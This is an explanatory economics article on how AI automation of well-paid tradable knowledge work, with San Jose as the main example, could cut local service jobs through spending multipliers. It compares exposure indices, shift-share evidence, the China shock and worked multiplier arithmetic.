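# Local service job losses when AI automates high-wage knowledge work

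## Why a lost software job can cost a waiter's job

When a city loses well-paid jobs, it usually also loses jobs at the restaurants, hair salons, clinics and building firms where the people who held them spent their money. Economists have long studied this process in towns that lost factories and mines. The same could happen in cities that depend on software, finance and consulting, because AI can now do a growing part of that work. The number of service jobs lost would depend on how much the displaced workers earned, where they spent it, where the money their employers save ends up, and whether people stay in the city.

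### Tradable work and local service jobs

Apple designs phones and software in the San Jose metropolitan area, the core of Silicon Valley in California, and sells them all over the world. Work like this, whose product goes mainly to buyers outside the city, is tradable. Car making is another example. The waiter who brings an Apple engineer lunch has a local service job, which serves people and firms in the same city. Economists call such jobs non-tradable, and they include nursing, hairdressing and building. Investment banking is also a service, but it is tradable because its customers are mainly outside the city.

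The tradable work most exposed to AI is knowledge work, meaning high-wage office work done mostly by graduates, such as writing software or advising companies. An accountant who prepares tax returns for San Jose restaurants also works in an office but serves local customers, so the job counts as local service work, like a waiter's.

About a third of workers in the United States and Sweden hold tradable jobs and about two thirds hold local service jobs, according to *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012). The split is rough because it depends on which jobs count as tradable. The paper's own Swedish calculations count farming, fishing, mining and manufacturing as tradable and every service as local, even software sold to customers abroad. Under that rule, only 18.8 percent of Swedish workers held tradable jobs in 2007. Frocrain and Giraud (2017)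 counted some services in France as tradable and found that growth in those jobs mostly benefited major cities and tourist areas. The definition matters more than usual for AI, because counting every service as local leaves the knowledge jobs that AI might automate out of the tradable group.

Local service workers are the majority, but many of their jobs depend on money that the minority in tradable jobs brings in from outside the area. The local multiplier is the number of local service jobs gained or lost per tradable job, not counting the tradable job itself. Brookings' *Multiplier Effects*, a commentary on a book by Enrico Moretti, gives the example of Apple, which employed 12,000 people in Cupertino, a town in the San Jose area. Moretti credited the company with more than 60,000 additional service jobs in the metropolitan area, 36,000 of them unskilled. The 60,000 figure is an estimate: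 12,000 times five, Moretti's average multiplier for high-tech jobs across 320 metropolitan areas. Other estimates are lower, and van Dijk (2017), in *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*, found a multiplier of 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage tradable workers.

### The chain of effects

If new engineers create work for waiters, losing engineers should destroy some of it. The steps run in this order:

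1. AI displaces knowledge workers. Employers lay people off, or stop replacing those who leave.
2. The city's income falls. Part of the payroll that employers save goes to the AI supplier as fees and to shareholders as dividends, and many of the recipients live elsewhere. Income that leaves the city in this way is leakage.
3. Residents and firms buy fewer local services. The former engineer eats at home and puts off the new kitchen, and the employer needs fewer cleaners and caterers.
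4. Service employers cut jobs or hours, and their workers in turn have less to spend.
5. Some people move away, which eases the competition for the remaining jobs but also removes customers.
6. The city recovers or it does not. Lower rents and wages may attract new employers. On the other side stand agglomeration effects, the productivity gains that firms and workers get from being near many others in related work, which a shrinking industry loses.

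Any of these links can be weak. Moretti and Thulin's account of job growth, applied to job losses, suggests that the effect on services is larger where residents spend more of their income on them, where those services take more labour to provide, and where the tradable jobs pay well. Growth also raises local wages and housing costs, which crowds out some other jobs, so a decline should lower those costs and save a few jobs.

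In a recent model, lower local spending is a cause of further automation as well as a result of it. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a region of law offices, design studios and similar firms, each of which either keeps a team of specialists or hands much of the team's work to AI that it pays for by use. Specialists spend their wages locally, while AI fees leave the region, so each firm's payroll helps fund the other firms' sales. For some range of technologies, the region can settle with all firms keeping their teams or with all firms automating. Every firm earns more when all keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone in an automated region would lose money.

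This loop is theoretical and has not been measured. It assumes that teams earn a wider margin on each dollar of sales than AI does, and that displaced workers do not immediately replace their lost earnings locally. The loop is also harder to apply to San Jose, because it works through sales to local customers, and a company like Apple sells mostly to people elsewhere.

### What counts as a city

An engineer may work in Cupertino, live in San Jose and eat out in Sunnyvale. Economists therefore study local labour markets, which are areas where most people both live and work. Studies of the United States use metropolitan areas or commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by commuting. The 722 commuting zones cover the whole mainland. Sweden's 290 municipalities form 72 such regions.

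A study can miss local service job losses if the area it measures is too small, because the restaurant that closes may lie just outside it, or if it measures the whole country, because gains elsewhere can hide local losses. The China shock was the loss of US manufacturing jobs to fast-growing imports from China, mainly from the 1990s to about 2010. During that period, national unemployment stayed fairly low outside major downturns, but unemployment was persistently higher in manufacturing-heavy cities such as Detroit, as Fortune (2026) noted in a comparison with AI layoffs.

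### Exposure and displacement

Most figures on AI and cities measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* estimates that 43 percent of workers in San Jose could see generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code, shift half or more of their tasks, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. Exposure may never lead to displacement, the elimination of a job because AI does the work, so these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

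In the model of Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, 2024), an industry's payroll falls in proportion to the share of human tasks that AI takes over and rises in proportion to the industry's revenue. If AI takes over a tenth of the tasks in software and revenue doesn't change, payroll falls by a tenth. If lower prices attract enough customers to raise revenue by about 11 percent, payroll stays the same. The effect on a software city therefore depends on how much more software customers buy when the price drops. Even a city with very high exposure to AI might lose no pay at all, and its restaurants would then lose no business as a result.

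*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, tries to forecast job losses directly. It gives computer programmers an exposure score of 97 out of 100 but projects that 55 percent of programming jobs will be lost. Its middle scenario puts 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs at risk over two to five years. The range runs from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how fast firms adopt AI, and leaves out any new jobs AI might create. Because the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, these figures are better read as scenarios than as predictions.

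The same index puts the expected job loss in hotels and food service at 0.6 percent, the lowest of any sector, because AI is poor at physical tasks such as carrying plates. But that figure covers only work that AI takes over. It leaves out jobs lost when a restaurant closes because its lunch customers lost their own jobs.

Evidence on whether AI has already displaced workers in exposed jobs is mixed. The literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites several studies that found falling demand for highly exposed work, others that cast doubt on AI as the cause, and limited signs of any effect on the labour market as a whole. It also reports that in firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors; dismissals played little part. The chain of local job losses might therefore begin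 with reduced hiring, which can lower a city's income even if no firm announces layoffs.

### The shift-share design

When a city loses software jobs and then restaurant jobs, the first loss may have caused the second, or rising crime may have driven away both engineers and diners. To tell these explanations apart, economists look for changes that came from outside the city, usually with a shift-share design. This design combines the city's initial mix of industries (the shares) with how each industry changed nationally (the shifts).

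Two imaginary cities, Alder and Birch, have only two tradable industries, software and furniture. Nationally, software employment falls by 10 percent and furniture employment by 2 percent.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Initial share of tradable jobs in software | 80% | 20% |
| Initial share of tradable jobs in furniture | 20% | 80% |
| Predicted change in tradable jobs | −8.4% | −3.6% |
| Observed change in tradable jobs | −12.0% | −3.0% |
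| Observed change in local service jobs | −3.0% | −0.6% |

The predicted change in tradable jobs is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−2) = −8.4 percent for Alder and 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−2) = −3.6 percent for Birch. With more industries, the sum has more terms. Alder actually lost 12 percent of its tradable jobs, but the extra loss may have a purely local cause, such as the crime wave, so the method uses predicted tradable losses instead of actual ones. Alder's predicted loss is 4.8 points larger than Birch's, and its loss of local service jobs is 2.4 points larger. Each additional percentage point of predicted tradable loss therefore goes with an additional loss of 0.5 percentage points in local service jobs.

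Comparing two cities can't prove the effect, since they may differ in many other ways. Studies cover dozens of industries and often hundreds of places, and they use the prediction to isolate the part of the observed change in tradable jobs that came from outside. In the best-known study of the China shock, the shares were each region's employment by industry, and the shifts were the growth of Chinese imports in countries other than the United States, so that purely American events could not drive the result.

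The shift-share method still needs one of two assumptions, which Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) set out in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*. The first is that the national shifts are as good as random and that there are many of them. The second is that, without the shock, places with a lot of software employment would have developed like places with little. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) showed in *Bartik Instruments* that typical uses of the method rely on the second. Both assumptions are harder to defend for AI. The knowledge work it affects is concentrated in a handful of industries, so there are few shifts to average over. Since 2022, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom have also affected software cities in particular, so it is hard to argue that without AI they would have developed like other places.

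Moretti and Thulin left Stockholm out of their main Swedish estimates because the city is so large that national changes partly reflect what happens there. Silicon Valley poses much the same problem for estimates about American software, because it is such a large part of the industry.

The design also measures only differences between places. If AI made every place richer or poorer by the same amount, comparing Alder with Birch would not reveal it. In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Huang (2025) found that commuting zones where more firms adopted AI did worse than the rest between 2010 and 2021. But when Huang put that gap into a model of the whole economy, the estimated effect of one more AI-using firm per thousand on the national employment rate (the share of working-age people with a job) ranged from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points, depending on how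 much money AI saved.

### Why the question is new

Earlier automation mostly affected routine factory and clerical work. Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* that generative AI instead reaches cognitive and non-routine tasks, especially in middle- to higher-paid professions. This changes which places are most exposed. Small towns and industrial areas were most at risk from robots, while San Jose, New York and Washington looked fairly safe.

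Moretti and Thulin concluded that municipalities wanting more jobs should try to attract high-tech employers with highly educated workers, because those jobs supported the most local service jobs. If this multiplier effect also works in reverse, cities that successfully followed this advice stand to lose the most local service jobs, such as waiters' jobs, for each engineering job that disappears.

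The advice also assumed that new technology would keep raising the value of skilled workers. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. After ChatGPT's release, Beijing neighbourhoods highly exposed to generative AI had a growing supply of skilled workers and stagnant wages. The study covers only one city and examines wages, so it is evidence about the income link but not about service jobs.

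No study has yet measured the whole chain from high-wage jobs lost to AI to local service jobs lost as a result. Huang's study comes closest. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption went with an employment rate 0.98 percentage points lower and average annual wages 2.3 percent lower, and low-skill services were among the sectors that lost most. Lower pay and fewer service jobs in the same places could fit this chain, but the losses fell mainly on middle-skill workers and on people outside science and engineering, so there was no collapse in high-wage pay to start it. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and include technologies such as driverless warehouse vehicles.

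Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied the same 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2020, and their study has a similar limit. According to Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary of their work, AI adoption lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points. Services accounted for about 60 percent of the fall, but that category includes banks as well as cafés, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how many workers were clerks replaced by AI and how many were waiters whose customers had less to spend. Workers in the top tenth of the wage distribution gained jobs.

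Forecasters have had to rely on older shocks instead. Rochester Beacon's *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how the labour economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy used the experience of displaced manufacturing workers in the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes, as a starting point for predicting how workers in places like San Jose might fare. Most of the measured evidence on the later steps in the chain comes from the same kind of place, where the people who lost their jobs had made steel or furniture and earned much less than a software engineer.

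## Which cities hold the exposed jobs

San Jose ranks at or near the top of most lists of American cities by exposure to AI, but researchers disagree about how much more exposed it is than other cities. The difference matters to local service workers such as waiters and hairdressers, because a city recovers more easily from job losses that are small relative to its economy.

### From tasks to cities

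Most estimates of jobs' exposure to AI start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Human experts and an early version of GPT-4 each rated the tasks and mostly agreed. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

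A city's exposure is the average exposure of its workers. Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* shows the calculation for Abilene, Texas, using a score that combines Eloundou's ratings with two older ones. Chief executives have an exposure of 0.63 and Abilene has 50 of them, so they add 31.5 to the total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by the 63,940 workers covered gives Abilene a score of 0.50.

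This method assigns a programmer in San Jose the same exposure as a programmer in Toledo, Ohio, so a city's exposure depends only on its mix of occupations.

Brookings applied Eloundou's ratings to the whole country. The highly exposed areas include San Jose (43 percent), San Francisco, Durham in North Carolina, New York and Washington. Las Vegas (31 percent), Toledo in Ohio and Fort Wayne in Indiana are among the least exposed. The average is 35 percent in metropolitan areas and 30 percent elsewhere. California's counties alone cover almost the full range, from 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, to 26.7 percent in rural Mono County.

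Brookings describes these figures as the share of workers who could see half or more of their tasks affected, but its method note describes multiplying each occupation's average rating by local employment and adding up the results, which would give the average share of tasks exposed. If 40 percent of every worker's tasks in a city were exposed, the city would score 40 percent on the average but zero on the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed. The figures are therefore more reliable for ranking cities than for counting exposed jobs.

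Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, scored the AI exposure of 386 metropolitan areas from the skills listed in their job advertisements over the year to May 2026. San Jose scored 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The average was 44, and the lowest scores were about 40, in places such as Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. Two small defence centres, Lexington Park in Maryland and Huntsville in Alabama, made the top ten because their employers advertise many engineering jobs. The scores reflect where firms are hiring, which may differ from where people work. If San Jose firms stopped advertising for programmers, the city's score would fall even if thousands of programmers still worked there.

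### Indices built on actual use

Eloundou's ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so newer indices also draw on records of what people use AI for. Anthropic's "observed exposure" counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. It gives full weight to tasks Claude carries out on its own and half weight to tasks where a person works with Claude.

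Even in computer and mathematical occupations, among the most exposed fields, Claude use covers only 33 percent of tasks, while AI could speed up 94 percent by Eloundou's ratings. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Cooks, bartenders and dishwashers are among the 30 percent of workers with no coverage.

In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) used Anthropic's estimates to score counties and states by how exposed their jobs are. The 100 most exposed counties, which include Santa Clara, San Francisco and New York County, scored between 14 and 19 percent. Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota scored between 10 and 11 percent. Arizona and Georgia were among the 15 most exposed states, possibly because customer service work ranks high in Anthropic's data. A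 call centre can bring outside money into a city as a software firm does, but it pays much less, so losing one of its jobs would probably eliminate fewer restaurant jobs than losing a software job.

Claude use is also more uneven across occupations than exposure scores suggest. Adhikari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence & Labor*, compared seven exposure measures with Claude use and found that people in computing jobs use it more than their scores predict, while office and administrative staff use it less. The most exposed tenth of occupations accounted for about 45 percent of use. Cities with many programmers therefore stand out more in an index based on use than in one based on exposure scores.

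*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Microsoft's records of computer use to estimate the share of working-age people in each county who use AI tools, whatever their jobs. For counties with little data, the estimates also draw on neighbouring counties and the age of the population. The share was 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, a much wider gap than Brookings found in exposure. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, Washington ranked first, and Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also ranked high.

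That ranking is a weak guide to job losses. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 had an unusually large share of people aged 18 to 24, and many of those users are probably students. The data also come mainly from Microsoft users on desktops and laptops, who may differ from other people, as the researchers acknowledge. An engineer in Cupertino who works on an Apple laptop may not appear in the data.

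### How Tufts projects job losses

The job-loss projections in Digital Planet's American AI Jobs Risk Index, published in March 2026, do not come from its exposure scores. They start from the use of Claude and of Microsoft's Copilot:

1. The researchers measured how much people use the two systems to automate each type of work activity, relative to how common that activity is in the economy. They assumed that AI already does 25 percent of the most automated activities and scaled the rest to match.
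2. They moved every activity the same distance along an S-shaped growth curve. In the middle scenario, an activity that is 1 percent automated today rises to 60 percent, one at 10 percent rises to 94 percent, and one at 25 percent rises to 98 percent.
3. For each occupation they calculated how much work would remain and how much expertise it would need. They converted this into a change in employment using a relationship that David Autor and Neil Thompson found in data from recent decades.
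4. They reduced the projected loss for physical jobs, by a third, by two thirds or to zero.
5. They multiplied each occupation's loss rate by the number of people who hold that job in each area, and then by their median pay.

The second step is the least well supported. Nobody has observed an activity going from 1 percent to 60 percent automated along this curve, and the methodology has no rule for converting distance along the curve into years, even though the published forecast covers two to five years. The wide range around the middle estimate of 9.3 million lost jobs comes from using slower and faster curves.

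By this method, San Jose would lose a larger share of its jobs than any other major metropolitan area. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh also have high projected losses, as do university towns such as Boulder, Ithaca and Ann Arbor. The District of Columbia would lose 11.3 percent of its jobs, compared with about 6 percent nationally. New York would lose the most jobs, more than 600,000 of its roughly 9 million, but that share of about 7 percent is only slightly above the national rate. Among the 25 largest areas, San Antonio, Riverside in California, St. Louis and Orlando are some of the least affected.

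The lost jobs would also pay more than average. In the middle scenario, workers lose $757 billion in income a year, or about $81,000 per job, compared with an average of roughly $66,000 for all jobs in the index. Fortune reported a $200 billion loss alongside the 9.3 million jobs, but that is the low end of the range. An estimate of lost restaurant spending based on Fortune's figure would count only about a quarter of the income lost in the middle scenario.

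Digital Planet left out new jobs because it judged the evidence on them, which comes largely from employer surveys, too thin. The omission probably matters most in the cities at the top of the list. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Where are the digital workers?*, the share of workers in the digital economy rose most in San Francisco, San Jose and Durham between 2019 and 2023. If AI creates new kinds of software work, these cities are likely places for it, and their net losses would be smaller than the index projects.

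### Is AI exposure as concentrated as the China shock?

The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, argues in *AI versus the China Shock* that AI will hit places much more evenly than Chinese imports did. It finds that the ten commuting zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the exposure of the average zone. For Chinese imports, the top ten had 5.8 times the average, the next 40 had 3.2 times and the 50 after that had 2.1 times.

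The group measured exposure to China by how much imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. In footwear, the increase was 77 percentage points. The group measured exposure to AI with Eloundou's ratings.

The United States loses about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and closures even outside recessions, and most of those workers find jobs in growing firms nearby or in other industries. When large losses are concentrated in one town, it has too few growing firms to rehire everyone, and its shops and restaurants lose customers as well. The central bank can't cut interest rates for that town alone. The group also argues that educated workers recover more easily from losing a job, which could shorten the damage.

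The ratios below compare the most exposed places with the average in each measure.

| Measure | Most exposed | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, exposure to generative AI | San Jose, 43% | Metropolitan areas, 35% | 1.2 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, exposed skills in job advertisements | San Jose, 59 | Metropolitan areas, 44 | 1.3 |
| Economic Innovation Group, exposure to AI | Top ten commuting zones | All commuting zones | 1.2 |
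| Digital Planet, projected job losses | District of Columbia, 11.3% | United States, 6.2% | 1.8 |
| Economic Innovation Group, exposure to Chinese imports | Top ten commuting zones | All commuting zones | 5.8 |

Exposure to AI looks similar from town to town because every town has bookkeepers, receptionists and teachers, whose jobs all include some tasks that AI could speed up. By contrast, 82 percent of American workers had no exposure to Chinese imports, so a town with shoe factories was far more exposed than average.

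Digital Planet's projections are more uneven because its method reduces projected losses in many occupations to nearly zero. Its exposure score for programmers is about seven times the score for fast-food workers, but its projected loss rate in the information industry, which includes software, is 18.3 percent, about thirty times the 0.6 percent in hotels and food service. The method gives no extra weight to tradable work, but programmers and analysts use AI heavily and often work for firms with customers elsewhere.

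Even in these projections, the effects of AI are much less geographically concentrated than those of the China shock were. The District of Columbia's ratio of 1.8 probably overstates the gap for the whole Washington area, because the District is only the area's centre, where office jobs cluster. The Economic Innovation Group's main point therefore holds even with figures from the index that seems to contradict it.

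Its comparison has a weakness, because it sets what AI could do against what Chinese imports actually did. The group says that no directly comparable measure exists for AI. A 1991 forecast that counted every worker whose product could be imported would have included most of manufacturing, and it would have shown exposure spread much more evenly across the country than it was by 2007. Only about a third of manufacturing workers turned out to be in the industries where imports grew most. If AI displaces programmers and analysts but not bookkeepers and teachers, job losses will be more concentrated than today's exposure scores suggest.

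High exposure may also lead to few job losses. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving overseas. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

### Exposed work with local customers

An estimate of lost service jobs needs the number of tradable jobs that AI displaces, and general exposure scores are a poor substitute for it. Take Alder and Birch, the two imaginary cities from the earlier example, and give each of them 100,000 workers:

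| | Exposure score | Jobs in Alder | Jobs in Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Furniture making | 0.2 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Local office work | 0.7 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Hands-on local services | 0.2 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| **Average exposure** | | **0.49** | **0.37** |

Alder has four times as many software jobs as Birch, but its average exposure is only 1.3 times as high. If AI displaced a tenth of the software workers in both cities, Alder would lose 2,400 tradable jobs and Birch 600, and Alder's restaurants would lose about four times as much business as Birch's. The averages reflect little of this difference because they also include the 25,000 local office workers in each city.

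Office workers who serve local clients can lose their jobs to AI too, but the city loses less income as a result. If AI drafts wills in San Jose and lawyers' fees fall, the lawyers earn less, but their clients, who live nearby, have more to spend in local restaurants. If AI writes software and the price falls, most of the savings go to customers in other places. The local multiplier measures the effect of tradable jobs, so applying it to lawyers who draft wills would overstate the damage.

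The Tufts figures also combine tradable knowledge work with jobs that serve local people. Of the 9.3 million jobs at risk, about 3.6 million are in information, finance, professional services and company management, the industries that contain most tradable knowledge work. Another 2.5 million are in education, health care and retail, which mostly serve local people. New York's 600,000 lost jobs would include many teachers and hospital administrators.

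Economists usually classify work as tradable or local by how unevenly it is spread across places. Hairdressers are spread roughly in proportion to population, while investment bankers cluster in a few places. Gervais and Jensen (2019), in *The tradability of services*, compared where 969 US industries produce with where their customers are. Services were harder to trade than goods on average, but tradability varied considerably among industries within the same broad sector.

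Other researchers classify jobs by occupation instead of industry. *The Coherence of US cities* (2025) treats the most local occupations, which employ 70 percent of workers, as non-tradable. For England and Wales, *Parametric and structure-aware information theory for multi-scale analysis of composition* (2026) classifies 42 occupations, employing 24.2 percent of the workforce, as tradable, including legal and finance professions.

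Sorting whole occupations this way groups a small-town lawyer who handles house sales with a London lawyer who handles international mergers. A common shortcut is to compare a city with a typical one and count only the excess as tradable. Digital-economy workers make up 2 percent of the workforce in the median US metropolitan area, according to the Economic Innovation Group. If they made up 10 percent in some city, roughly 8 percent of its workforce would probably be serving customers elsewhere. This estimate is crude because residents of a rich city may also buy more software and legal advice than average.

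Taxpayers across the country pay for federal offices in Washington and much of the defence engineering in Huntsville, so these jobs bring in outside money much as software exports do. A researcher who classed all government jobs as local would miss much of Washington's risk.

Digital Planet's data are better than exposure scores for calculating spillovers because they estimate the pay lost in each occupation and area. But the loss rates depend on the assumed growth curve. A more transparent method would count a city's tradable knowledge jobs, use their actual pay, and try several displacement rates. It would use exposure scores only to choose which occupations to include.

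Even that would miss job losses that begin with layoffs in other cities. Las Vegas has one of the lowest exposure scores in the country, but its hotels and casinos sell mainly to visitors, so much of its service work is tradable. If engineers and bankers elsewhere lost their jobs and stopped travelling, Las Vegas could lose hotel jobs that AI cannot do, even though none of these indices would have shown the city as exposed.

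## How lost pay becomes lost service jobs, and why automation differs from a closure

Economists worked out how a change in local pay affects service jobs in cities where a factory opens or closes. The calculation is different for automation, because the employer keeps producing and the pay it saves goes to someone else.

### Moretti's framework

In Moretti's account, as Moretti and Thulin set it out, a city sells some products, called tradable, to the whole country and others only to its own residents. The national market sets the price of software, so a San Jose software firm can't raise its prices when local rents rise, but a San Jose barber can because every other barber nearby pays the same rents. Workers switch freely between tradable and local jobs within the city, so wages in the two move together. Workers also move between cities, but many prefer the place they live in and will accept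 somewhat lower pay to stay.

Losing well-paid tradable jobs does more damage to local services than losing lower-paid ones, because an engineer has more income to lose than a factory worker and richer households tend to spend a larger share of their income on personal services. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, estimates that the top fifth of earners accounted for 57 percent of American consumer spending between 2020 and mid-2025. Local job losses also depend on what people stop buying, since a $1,000 cut in spending on haircuts destroys more local work than the same cut in spending on petrol.

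Falling wages and rents then bring back some of the jobs, since a salon with cheaper premises can survive on fewer customers. Employers that sell to the rest of the country, such as a maker of medical devices, also find the city cheaper and may hire some of the displaced workers. How much this helps depends on housing and on how readily people move. In a growing city where builders can't add many homes, new jobs mostly push up rents, which holds the multiplier down. If the same process works in reverse, San Jose's rents could fall a long way, which would help its remaining employers. But falling house prices would also make homeowners poorer, and they would put off spending on things like new kitchens.

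### Suppliers, agglomeration and congestion

*Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) describes four channels, one of which is household spending. Another is purchases from suppliers. A software firm buys cleaning, catering and legal advice, and the firms that provide them buy from others in turn. The number of jobs this supports depends on how much an industry buys from other firms and how much of that it buys locally.

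Agglomeration effects are a separate channel. Firms in a large cluster have a wide choice of specialised workers and suppliers, and they pick up ideas and staff from one another. Bartik and Sotherland take Silicon Valley's survival, despite its high costs, as evidence that these gains are real. They are less sure that adding or losing one firm makes a difference. The gains may flatten out once a cluster reaches a certain size, although there is little direct evidence that they do. If they do, San Jose could lose a twentieth of its engineers with little loss of productivity among the rest, while losing half might do serious harm.

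Congestion works in the opposite direction. Growth raises rents and wages and adds traffic, and decline eases all three. Congestion includes Moretti's offset from wages and rents, and also things without a price, such as a shortage of building land.

The channels take effect at different speeds. In a growing city, Bartik and Sotherland expect the multiplier to rise for a while as firms expand to meet new demand, then shrink as costs rise. In a declining city, service jobs would keep disappearing for some years as struggling restaurants gradually close, then some would return as rents and wages fall. Weaker agglomeration could cancel that recovery by making the city less attractive to new employers.

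City planners often estimate multipliers with input-output models, which trace what each industry buys from the others. These models hold buying patterns fixed even when prices change, so they miss congestion and tend to overstate the multiplier. They also leave out agglomeration, and that omission can make them understate it.

### The arithmetic of lost spending

The spending channel is simple enough to work out by hand. It needs four quantities:

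- Y is the yearly after-tax pay that the displaced worker loses.
- s is the share of pay that people spend on local services.
- q is the yearly revenue a service firm needs for each job it supports.
- w is a service worker's yearly after-tax pay.

The displaced worker stops spending sY on local services. Service firms need q for each job, so they cut sY/q jobs. Each service worker who loses a job stops spending sw, which costs a further sw/q jobs, and those workers cut their spending in turn. Each round is sw/q times the size of the round before, so the total number of service jobs lost per tradable job is

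m = (sY/q) × [1 + sw/q + (sw/q)² + …] = (sY/q) / (1 − sw/q).

Take an engineer who loses $120,000 a year after tax, in a city where people spend half their pay on local services, a service job needs $100,000 of revenue, and a service worker takes home $40,000. These are round numbers for illustration. The first round costs 0.6 jobs, the next 0.12 and the one after that 0.024. The total is 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75, or three service jobs for every four engineers. Changing one value at a time gives:

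| Change | Service jobs lost per tradable job |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 0.75 |
| The displaced worker is a factory worker who took home $45,000 | 0.28 |
| The engineer finds a local job at half the old pay | 0.38 |
| People spend 40 percent of their pay on local services | 0.57 |
| People spend 60 percent of their pay on local services | 0.95 |
| A service job needs only $80,000 of revenue | 1.00 |

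The formula leaves out taxes and the supplier, agglomeration and congestion channels. An engineer's state and local taxes help pay for teachers and bus drivers, so their jobs are also at risk. In the short run the formula may exaggerate the loss, because people with savings or severance pay can keep eating out for months. And s should be the share of the *lost* income that people would have spent locally. That share may differ from the average, because families under pressure usually give up restaurant meals before they give up their home.

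Spending alone can't explain the largest measured multipliers. An engineer would need take-home pay of $800,000 to support Moretti's five service jobs per high-tech job, with the other values unchanged. Even van Dijk's estimate of 2.0 for high-wage workers would require $320,000. Either the other channels account for most of these service jobs or the estimates are too high.

### Where the saved pay goes

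When a plant closes, its output, profits, payroll and orders from local suppliers end. A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps selling software or advice, and the money it saves on their pay goes to its remaining staff, owners, customers and AI supplier. Factory robots are a closer precedent than plant closures, because a plant that installs robots also keeps producing.

Suppose that employing the engineer cost the firm $200,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, and that each of the four groups receives a quarter of the saving. The table shows how much of the saving returns to service firms in the city.

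| Who receives $50,000 | Assumption | Spent on services in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining staff | They pay tax and spend as the engineer did | $15,000 |
| Owners | A tenth live in the city; they spend half of the gain, and half of that on local services | $1,250 |
| Customers | One in a hundred lives in the city and spends half of the saving on local services | $250 |
| AI supplier | It is based elsewhere | $0 |
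| **Total** | | **$16,500** |

The engineer used to spend $60,000 on local services, so the net loss is $43,500, and the multiplier falls from 0.75 to 0.54. Nearly all of the difference comes from spending by the remaining staff. If their share went to the owners instead, only $2,750 would return to local services and the multiplier would be 0.72, close to the 0.75 that would result if the pay vanished. A closure would still do more harm overall, because it also ends orders from local suppliers and any profits that local owners earned. Whether AI raises the pay of workers who keep their jobs is therefore one of the most important unknowns for local service workers. The stagnant wages in Beijing's most exposed neighbourhoods are discouraging, although this evidence comes from a single city.

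Local losses are larger than national ones because most software customers live elsewhere. Moretti and Thulin make the related point about growth that a multiplier for local services measured in one city is an upper limit for the country as a whole.

Shareholders spend less of a gain than workers do, though the gap is easy to exaggerate. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that spending responds less to changes in the wealth of high-income households, and that the concentration of wealth among them helps explain why Americans now spend less of each extra dollar of wealth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) combines these estimates with data on share ownership. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent held 50.2 percent of shares and the next 9 percent held 37.2 percent. On these figures, a dollar of extra share value from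 AI adds about 1.6 cents to consumption.

The 1.6 cents is yearly spending per dollar of wealth, while the 50 cents that the engineer spent on local services is per dollar of yearly pay, so the two can't be compared directly. If investors value a company at twenty times its yearly profits, saving $1 a year adds about $20 to its value. At 1.6 cents per dollar, the owners would spend about 32 cents more each year. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimated 3.2 cents a year per dollar of stock wealth, which would give 64 cents. The table assumes that owners spend half of the gain, which is between these two results.

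Where the owners live matters at least as much. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that when share prices rose, employment and payroll in local services grew in areas whose residents held more stock, while tradable employment did not change. Gains from automation should likewise create service jobs near the shareholders. San Jose has an advantage because many of its engineers and founders own shares in the companies they work for. A city whose offices belong to distant companies gains few of these jobs.

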